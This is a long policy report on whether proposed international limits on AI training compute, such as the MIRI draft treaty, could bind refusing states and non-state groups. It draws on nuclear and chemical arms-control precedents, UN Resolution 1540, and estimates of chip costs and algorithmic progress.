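# Would limits on AI computing bind terrorist groups and rogue states? The enforcement problem and the nuclear and chemical record

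## What limits on computing would forbid, and who could ignore them

Compute limits are proposed rules that would slow or stop the development of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) by restricting the computing power, or "compute", used to build it. Some would cap the size of a single training run. Others would cap the number of specialised chips that anyone may hold without supervision, or control who may buy them. Most of these proposals rely on an international agreement, but a treaty binds only the governments that accept it, which has already been a problem for arms control. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, was not a government and could not have joined a treaty. Whether compute limits would hold back actors like these depends first on what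 the limits forbid.

### Why the proposals aim at chips

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models and send them across borders, but compute comes from machines that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating compute, which rests on this difference. Outsiders can detect large AI projects because they need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, inspectors can count them and the operations they perform, and only a few companies make the best ones. These chips are also a tiny share of all chips, roughly one in 400,000 by an estimate cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield,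 2024), so a rule about them need not cover phones and laptops.

Compute is only a stand-in for the model abilities that people fear. Nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, and by the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the model exists and someone may steal it. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests also miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Compute's main appeal is that a developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run beforehand. But the stand-in sometimes fails, and Sastry and colleagues list small, specialised models with dangerous abilities among the things compute rules would not catch.

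A computer trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model performs well. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a question or do a job. Training a leading model can occupy a large part of a company's chips for months. Afterwards the owner can run many copies, each on far less hardware.

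The size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as many. FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware, and an agreement can set its threshold in either unit, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains. Because chips differ in speed, drafters convert them to H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 operations.

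An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Once thousands of people have the file, no government can recall it.

### A complete proposal: the MIRI draft

The most detailed draft treaty so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles with commentary. They call their own numbers best guesses. The central limits are these:

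| Activity | Size | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Prior report, approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Holding AI chips together or networked | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

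The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, less computing than developers were already using. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3×10^24 FLOP for its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10^24. By 2024, the common threshold for extra government scrutiny, with no ban attached, was 10^26, a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave a margin, because better algorithms get more ability from the same number of operations.

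The limit on chips is meant to enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Running in a faster 8-bit format at half their maximum speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. So a person with a legal, unmonitored set of chips could break the reporting rule in about a week, but would need two years to reach the size that the draft bans outright. These limits would cover clusters small enough for a small firm to buy, whereas Sastry and colleagues had advised governments to regulate only industrial-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

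The draft's governing council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and each can veto decisions. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from inspectors from both countries, who must be physically present. Every party has 120 days to find its larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better chips, since progress there would let people do more with hardware below the limits. States outside the agreement could expect to be refused AI chips and the machines that make them. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes against a project aimed at superintelligence. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training and chip limits but a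 council of fifteen states, which decides most questions by majority vote.

The draft looks most dated in its treatment of running existing models. Its safeguards concentrate on training because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously good enough for their use to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that stronger models would also require controls on use, and that these would be more invasive. Fifteen months later Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, wrote that many in the industry were alarmed, in part by a report on AI speeding up AI research. An agreement signed now would have to deal with models that Scher and colleagues hoped to prevent.

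### A milder design

Belfield proposes something closer to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The NPT forbids most of its 191 parties from acquiring nuclear weapons, and it restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment to states that accept safeguards: declarations, inspections and monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new international agency would set safeguards for advanced AI development. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would sell them in large quantities only to states that met those safeguards. States could still train very large models under supervision, and a state that lost access to these exports could regain it by complying.

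This requires much less than the MIRI draft. It needs active participation from only a handful of supplier countries, and Belfield thinks it would more likely begin as a club of US allies without China. Those who refuse to take part would be left with aging chips, and new generations arrive so quickly that stockpiling would not get them to the frontier. That is a good argument that the penalty would matter to states that want to compete with the leading laboratories. But it gives little reason to expect the penalty to restrain a government or group content with a model two years behind the best, and for some harmful purposes an old model may be enough.

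### What exists in December 2026

No binding international limit on compute is in force. In July, Finke (2026) still treated such a cap as a proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, and had to look for precedents in treaties on weapons, warships and the ozone layer. No such limit has been adopted since. Some domestic and regional laws use FLOP thresholds, the main example being the European Union's AI Act, but they impose extra duties on developers of large training runs rather than forbidding the runs.

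Export controls are the closest thing to a working restriction. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to hold back China, and several allies followed with their own controls. These national laws restrict sellers, and the countries they target have made no commitments.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and letting the companies police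 themselves.

The companies have since begun to discuss limits among themselves. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text, taken before the later stages of its training. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that each laboratory measures perplexity on its own private code, so nobody can compare the scores. He added that a cap on this measure alone would push developers into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. In Kaplan's example, given in The Rupture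 Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score almost the same on prediction but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

That second objection matters for treaties too, because any limit on one stage of development gives developers a reason to shift their effort to another. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning as training and giving the later stages a separate cap. But the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic concerns laboratories that are willing to talk. Altman and Brockman's essay named no outside verifier or government overseer, and such an understanding would not bind a company or country that stayed out of it.

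### Five kinds of refuser

Holdouts fall into at least five different situations, and a measure that works on one can be useless against another. People who discuss holdouts tend to picture a single type, usually North Korea.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons. This did not violate the treaty, so other governments can use export controls and pressure but cannot cite a violation. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign an AI agreement and that some states with modest but real AI capacity would not. Those outside a treaty may still cooperate with it. Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, is not a party to the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

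A state can also join and then withdraw, taking with it whatever it built up as a member. The MIRI draft would require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment or have them disabled. It is hard to see why a government determined to leave would cooperate with that. Finke recommends only four months, about the time it took to build the quickest large AI data centre so far, so that members can leave fast enough to stay ahead if an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up.

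Some states stay in a treaty and cheat in secret. Iran was a member of the NPT while it carried out undeclared nuclear work, and foreign intelligence helped the IAEA uncover it. In such cases the other parties have a legal complaint and rights of inspection, but they first have to know where to look.

A fourth government may want to comply but be unable to. The MIRI draft obliges each party to stop forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction, and it assumes authorities that can obtain sales records, question technicians and send in the police. A state that has lost a province to an armed group, as Iraq did to the Islamic State in 2014, can do none of this in the lost territory. Sanctions against such a government would punish the wrong people, and it probably needs help instead.

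A treaty reaches non-state actors, such as companies, criminal gangs, terrorist groups and individuals, only through the laws and police of the country they are in. Under the chip limit in the MIRI draft, a group could lawfully own sixteen H100s, download an open-weight model and run it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop the use of models already released, and they aim only to prevent large modifications. A small group could still do whatever it can do now with those models after the agreement took effect.

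One country can pass through several of these situations. North Korea hid plutonium production while it was a party to the NPT, later announced its withdrawal, and has since behaved as an outsider. Its current status is disputed because, as Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

This is one reason to be wary of the phrase "rogue state", which Scher and colleagues use without defining. The term has no settled meaning in international law. American officials popularised it in the 1990s for a shifting list of adversaries that included Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration brought it back. Critics object that it treats very different governments as one problem and depends more on their hostility to Washington than on their conduct. Israel, India and Pakistan,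 for example, acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT but are seldom called rogue states. The term could be badly misleading for AI, because the refuser with the most chips might be a rich and respectable country. Scher and colleagues expect that even permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if the agreement suited their security and economic interests. "Refusing state" is a more accurate name for a government that stays out, withdraws or secretly breaks the rules.

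## How a rule can reach those who never agreed to it

A treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent, under article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard code on treaties. Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on a duty only by expressly accepting it in writing. If the United States, China and a hundred other governments agreed by treaty to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a government that had not joined could carry out such a run without breaking the treaty.

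Some of the MIRI draft's wording seems to overlook this. Its first article reserves for the parties the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Legally, the article can only commit the parties to withholding chips from outsiders, since it cannot take away an outsider's right to own them. A party that went further and used sabotage or bombs would have to justify its actions under the general law on the use of force.

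States can also withdraw their consent. Article X of the NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the departing state makes that judgement itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has a nearly identical clause with 90 days' notice. The MIRI draft copies the clause but requires longer notice.

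After North Korea left the NPT, the UN Security Council tried to deter other states from leaving. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, it promised to consider any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed as a member. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve a right to take back nuclear equipment if the buyer withdrew. A similar right to take back AI chips would depend on the departing government's cooperation, as the MIRI draft's exit terms do. Scher and colleagues mention mechanisms that would work without that cooperation. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large clusters, or new chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. The draft includes neither mechanism, and both would have to be in place before a dispute began.

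Governments have four main ways to extend a rule beyond the states that accepted it.

### Criminal law at home

A treaty can require its parties to pass laws that bind their own residents. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the usual model. Each party must forbid people on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to states, set criminal penalties for violations, and apply them to its own nationals abroad. The United States did this through an act of Congress in 1998 and Commerce Department regulations. The convention had come into force in April 1997, so a willing and well-organised government needed about eighteen months to pass the law, more than four times as long as the MIRI draft allows for gathering up a country's large clusters.

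This is the usual way to reach a company or a terrorist cell, and it works whether or not they respect the treaty. Police, prosecutors and courts enforce it. It fails where those authorities don't control the territory or don't want to investigate, and it is useless when the government itself is the offender.

The MIRI draft applies the method unevenly. Each party must prevent forbidden training by anyone in its jurisdiction, but the draft explicitly requires penalties only for forbidden research. For that research, each party must have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations severely enough to deter them. The draft lets each government decide how to punish someone who hoards chips or runs an illegal training job. A finished treaty would need something like article VII for those offences too, including its coverage of nationals abroad,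 because people can operate chips from another continent. Scher and colleagues consider a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to run chips in a third, and they make each state answerable for the part on its own soil. If the third country is not a party, the other two can still prosecute the company and the employee, but that would not remove the chips.

They also suggest that governments explore treating a researcher's deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court. This would make individuals directly liable. But unless the Security Council refers a case, the court generally relies on its members' consent, which covers crimes committed on their territory or by their nationals. The United States, China and Russia are not members.

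### Orders from the Security Council

The Security Council can bind a state that never signed the relevant treaty, because every UN member agreed in advance, in article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. When the Council identifies a threat to international peace, it can give orders under Chapter VII. Such an order needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

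UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, is the nearest thing to a precedent for AI chips. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had different members and rules, as the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* explains, and private manufacturers, shippers and brokers were increasingly supplying goods and knowledge for such weapons. In February 2004, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to passing nuclear technology abroad. President George W. Bush had already called for a resolution in a 2003 speech to the General Assembly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the five veto powers then debated an American draft among themselves for months before the ten elected members saw it.

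The text, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, gives every state three orders:

- It must give no support of any kind to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.
- It must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do any of these things, to attempt them, or to assist or finance them.
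- It must control the materials involved. This means accounting for them, guarding them, policing the border, and licensing exports and shipments in transit, with penalties for violators.

The resolution also set up a committee of the Council's members and asked each state to report to it within six months. States that lack the laws or the money can ask others for help.

States have a lot of discretion in how they carry out the orders. Their laws and controls must be "appropriate" and "effective", but the resolution defines neither word, and the committee cannot inspect or punish a country. The resolution closes a gap concerning terrorists and smugglers, but it does not require any state to give up its own weapons, so governments outside the NPT are as free to keep theirs as they were before.

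In Resolution 1887, the Council "calls upon" states outside the NPT to join and to follow the treaty's terms in the meantime, whereas in Resolution 1540 it "decides" that states shall act. The Council normally uses "calls upon" for a request and "decides" for an order, so India, Pakistan and Israel were under no new obligation to join. The Council has given binding orders to individual states, including North Korea, but it has never ordered all the holdouts to join a treaty.

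First reports under Resolution 1540 were due in October 2004. By March 2023, 185 states had filed one and eight had not, according to a United Nations record of the committee chair's briefing to the Security Council. No first reports had come in during the period the briefing covered. Only 38 states, about one in five, had submitted a voluntary action plan for carrying out the resolution.

The 185 governments that have filed reports include some with elaborate licensing systems and some that had little to describe. The total suggests that nearly every state accepts the resolution's authority, but it is weak evidence that a smuggler would be stopped. The committee finished its latest comprehensive review in 2022, and the Council then extended the committee's mandate by ten years, to 30 November 2032.

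The Council adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in 2004, but several governments objected to the method. Until 2001, the Council had mostly used its binding powers on a particular country or conflict. Resolution 1540 set general rules for every state, with no end date. That looks a lot like legislation, and the Charter does not describe the Council as a legislature. India warned that the Council was taking on legislative functions at the expense of the General Assembly. Pakistan, which sat on the Council and voted in favour, argued that the Council's fifteen members were not representative, and that five of them kept nuclear weapons and could veto any attempt to enforce disarmament on themselves.

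Supporters replied that the Charter lets the Council decide what threatens the peace and does not limit it to one crisis at a time. They added that a new treaty would have taken years, and some states would still have refused to join. That answer is fairly strong legally. But Pakistan's complaint would apply more strongly to AI, because two of the veto powers, the United States and China, are also home to the leading developers.

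### A duty not to supply outsiders

Parties can also promise not to help those who stay out. This doesn't require the outsiders' consent, because the duty falls on the seller and an outsider has no general right to buy. The NPT forbids its nuclear-armed parties to help other states build nuclear weapons, and the CWC forbids its parties to transfer chemical weapons to anyone.

The MIRI draft would bar its parties from supplying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and would restrict trade even among the parties themselves. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally be allowed, but the governing council would have to agree unanimously to any sale of chipmaking equipment, because a state might join, build up an industry and then leave.

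Another paragraph of the draft covers chips that have nothing to do with AI. A party could send an "advanced" chip to outsiders only if the agreement's technical body authorised and tracked the transfer, and the draft counts as advanced any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or better. That process dates from around 2011, and chips made with it are in ordinary phones and cars. The clause is odd because the case for regulating AI chips rests partly on their rarity, yet officials would have to authorise much of the everyday electronics trade with every country that had not signed. The draft does not specify whether a chip inside a finished car counts.

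A companion article forbids parties to assist prohibited research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. A ban on publishing cannot target outsiders alone, since anyone can read a paper on the open internet. Such a ban would also reverse current practice. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that export controls generally exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

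National licensing offices and customs services would enforce these duties. The duties bind only the parties and the companies under them, so a manufacturer in a country that stays out can sell to anyone. They also do nothing about chips and knowledge that an outsider already has. The draft deliberately lets outsiders rent computing power inside member states, where monitors would check that nobody was using it for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues note that parties could also ban these rentals, or cut outsiders off from using AI models over the internet.

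### Customary law

Customary international law can bind states that never signed a treaty. A customary rule forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and the Vienna Convention recognises that a treaty rule can become binding on outsiders in this way. A state that objects openly and consistently while the rule is forming is normally exempt, and the states most likely to reject limits on AI computing largely fit that description.

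The nuclear record is discouraging. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that customary international law contained no comprehensive and universal ban even on using nuclear weapons, half a century after their first use and a quarter of a century after the NPT took effect. No state has yet adopted a domestic rule against owning more than sixteen H100s, and such a rule is much further from being custom.

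Existing custom does apply to what states do with AI. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, points out that the same court applied the prohibition on the use of force and the laws of war to all weapons, whatever the technology. States also have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of another state. A government that sheltered a group planning attacks with AI would probably breach that duty. But these rules concern harmful conduct, while a compute limit is meant to apply earlier, when someone has only started running the chips. Enforcement is also weak, because custom has no police force and the International Court can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

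### What a "1540 for AI chips" would need

Of these four routes, only a Council resolution could impose a new and detailed rule on nearly every government at once, and any of the five veto powers could block it. The United States drafted the 2004 resolution, but on 22 September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Macron of France, which also has a veto, wanted stronger oversight but also wanted every region to develop its own computing power and language models. At the Security Council the same week, where OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke, the United States again rejected international controls, while China called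 for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). No such resolution is possible while the American position stands.

A narrow resolution aimed only at terrorists might get further, since the veto powers would give up nothing by passing it. Resolution 1540 already does part of this by requiring every state to outlaw private groups' attempts to make chemical weapons, whatever tools they use. That would cover a cell that consulted a chatbot. Brockmann adds that export controls already apply to AI models and training data intended for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A resolution on chips would have to go further and cover hardware held by people who have not yet shown any intention of making such weapons.

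That makes the controlled item much harder to define. Resolution 1540 could forbid all private possession because no private person has a lawful use for a nuclear bomb. It defines a non-state actor as anyone acting without a state's lawful authority in the activity concerned. Under that definition, a ban on non-state actors possessing AI chips would cover Microsoft, most universities and many hobbyists. The drafters would have to drop the outright ban and build on the third order, which covers accounting, guarding and export licences.

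A similar rule for AI computing would also need to define an AI chip. For weapons materials, Resolution 1540 borrowed its definitions from existing treaties, supplier arrangements and national control lists. No treaty lists AI chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates them from other advanced chips. Their draft leaves a precise definition to an annex and relies instead on its limit of sixteen H100-equivalents. This approach is technically sensible but awkward for customs officers, who can identify a chip in a crate but cannot tell how many others it will be used with.

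The limit would also need regular revision as chips and training methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, and the change would last thirty days. The Security Council would have to delegate a similar power or pass each revision without a veto from any of its five permanent members.

Models are harder to define than chips. Under the export rules Brockmann describes, software is usually controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and technical information only if it is "required" to reach the controlled performance. A general-purpose model rarely meets either test. It can also cross a border as a file that no customs officer sees. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article on the website of the UN's crime and justice research institute, lists similar difficulties in applying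 Resolution 1540 to AI, including defining the items and verifying how the buyer will use them. It warns that the effort could shift the resolution's focus from non-state actors to states. That shift might help compute limits, since states have the most chips among those who refuse the limits, but it would lose the support of governments that accepted Resolution 1540 because it did not target them.

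Finally, states would have to be able to enforce the rule. Eight of them could not or would not produce a first report on weapons of mass destruction in more than eighteen years, and a report is far easier to produce than a register of computer equipment. Weak enforcement matters less for large projects, since few countries have the electricity and data centres for them. But a country with no register and no inspectors would suit a group that wants to use a few dozen chips in secret. Resolution 1540 relies on voluntary offers of help to such countries. A chip resolution would need a budget to train and equip them, probably for years.

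### What international lawyers proposed in 2026

Lawyers responded to the year's alarm about AI mostly with proposals for governments that are willing to cooperate. In September, Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that warnings from the heads of AI companies made international legal efforts to regulate the technology urgent. Two months later, Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argued that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and independent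 auditors can check.

Other legal proposals also begin with states that consent. A contributor to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog compares four models for a world AI organisation and prefers an intergovernmental one, with places for experts and civil society. Such an organisation would normally need a founding treaty, which a government could decline to join.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build their AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to follow instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty. If this worked, a party to the treaty would find it harder to cheat by using its agents, and the other parties could trust its promises with less intrusive inspection. But the agents would enforce only obligations their government had accepted, and a state that refused to take part would build agents without the restriction. The proposal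 also does not address agents that private actors deploy.

Of these ideas, a bargain between the United States and China would most extend the law's reach. It would bring the support of two of the five countries with Security Council vetoes, and the two governments could include a no-supply duty from the start. By itself, the bargain would not bind anyone else. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, the researchers expect the next closest developer would also catch up, probably within a couple of years.

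## How much computing a refuser needs, and how fast the amount falls

How soon an outsider could catch up depends on how much computing it can gather and how much it needs. Chip prices and simple arithmetic give a fair idea of how much it can gather. The amount it needs falls every year as training methods improve, and published estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about two to a factor of sixty.

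### How long a training run takes

One formula gives the length of a training run:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved)

The last term is needed because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other. At half their 8-bit peak of about 2×10^15 operations per second each, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 operations per second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP takes two years. The table extends the calculation to larger clusters, using the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip from Scher and colleagues.

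| H100s | Cost of the chips | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours | 4 months |

A real project would take longer and cost more than these estimates. Training in 16-bit format, which is easier to get right, would double every training time in the table, and big clusters often achieve a smaller share of their peak speed. The prices leave out servers, networking, buildings and electricity. The formula also counts only one successful run, but developers use a lot of computing on experiments that fail.

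Even so, cost alone would not stop many refusers. The 9/11 Commission estimated that al-Qaeda spent $400,000 to $500,000 on the attacks of September 2001, about the price of sixteen H100s. Most armed groups could not afford a thousand chips, but one that taxes a territory could. Outside estimates put the Islamic State's revenue at around $1 billion or more a year at its height. Its difficulty would have been housing and powering the chips unnoticed. Even a poor state could afford ten thousand chips. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI. That would have paid for 48,000 H100s if North Korea had found a willing seller.

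A group that stays within the legal limit can't train a near-frontier model from scratch, but a state with ten thousand chips can perform 10^26 operations in four months. The largest training runs have probably passed that size already, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the computing used to train the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. A state with a fixed stock of chips would fall further behind the leaders every year if they kept scaling up.

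The table assumes that the chips are in one place. A refuser could instead split the thousand-chip cluster into about sixty-three sets of sixteen, each of which would look lawful on its own. Linking the sets would break the MIRI draft's rule on networked chips, but the rule could be enforced only if someone detected the link. Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, treats such distributed training as one of the main ways to build a dangerous model on small clusters. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

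### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, through better network designs, training procedures and data. This is usually called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a run that takes time T today will take T ÷ g^t after t years. At a threefold annual fall, the two-year run on sixteen H100s would take about 27 days after three years.

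The same reasoning shows how long a limit delays a refuser. Suppose a capability takes C FLOP today, the refuser can manage only c, and the amount required falls by a factor of g each year. The refuser must then wait ln(C/c) ÷ ln(g) years to reach the capability.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Today's two-year run, started three years from now | Wait until a 10^26 model needs only 10^24 | Wait until it needs only 10^22 |
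|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 91 days | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 27 days | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 18 hours | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50-fold | 8 minutes | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

The bottom row is a reason not to extrapolate the formula too far, since it's hard to believe that eight minutes of training on sixteen chips will ever produce a model that matches DeepSeek-V3. But the middle rows are realistic, and there the two rates give very different results. A limit that keeps a refuser to a hundredth of the computing used at the frontier delays it by about four years at one rate and two years at the other.

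With sixteen chips, the training run would take two years if it started today. If the computing needed falls to a third each year, the owner would finish more than four months earlier by waiting about nine months for improved methods and then training for eleven. An inspector who finds an idle cluster therefore can't conclude that its owner has given up.

For some years the standard estimate was that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold a year. That figure comes from a 2024 study of language models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, still relied on a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold. Newer estimates are mostly higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay published the same month by the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is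 between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least computing. It estimates a sixtyfold fall per year, which means the requirement halves every two months, but this estimate depends on a subjective weighting of the different levels of ability.

Two comparisons from Epoch AI's public table of models help explain why the estimates are so far apart. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1×10^25 FLOP. In December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on Epoch's general index of capability after 3.3×10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much. The computing needed therefore fell roughly threefold a year, or somewhat more because DeepSeek's model was better. But in June 2024 Google's small Gemma 2 9B, trained with only 4.3×10^23 FLOP, came within about two points of GPT-4's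 June 2023 version, inside the margin of error. That is a fiftyfold reduction in little more than a year. Google had trained Gemma partly on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation, so the total leaves out some of the computing behind it.

The data has deeper problems. Developers often keep their training compute secret, models can do better on benchmarks than in practice, and none of the estimates Epoch AI collected fully captures improvements in the later stages of training. Much of the measured progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

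Some of this progress may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes save more computing in larger training runs. In one experiment, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If this pattern holds, someone working with little computing gains less from each year's progress than the headline rates suggest. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying them to frontier training means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude.

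Catch-up estimates like MIRI's are more relevant to a refuser than estimates of progress at the frontier, because a refuser is copying something that already exists and knows it can be done. That is a reason to plan for a rate above the old threefold figure, perhaps around tenfold, without taking the sixtyfold figure literally.

If the computing needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP would have to start at 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two to keep that capability out of reach. Its allowance of sixteen unmonitored chips would also have to shrink to one or two after the first year. Barnett accepts that thresholds would have to keep falling, and that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

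### Whether the limits would slow the research

Algorithmic progress takes computing, because researchers have to test their ideas. A limit on chips might therefore slow the progress that undermines it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first attempt to measure this. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many innovations would have fit under various caps.

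Even a very strict cap, set at either the computing used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s, would have blocked only about half of the innovations. The researchers who invented the Transformer used a single machine with eight older chips, and about 4×10^19 FLOP across all the models in their paper. A quarter of the innovations were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and needed almost no computing in total, though some of these needed a lot of hardware for a short time. The MIRI draft would let anyone use 16 H100s, and about five times GPT-2's FLOP in a single run, without supervision, so at least half of the innovations would probably still have been possible.

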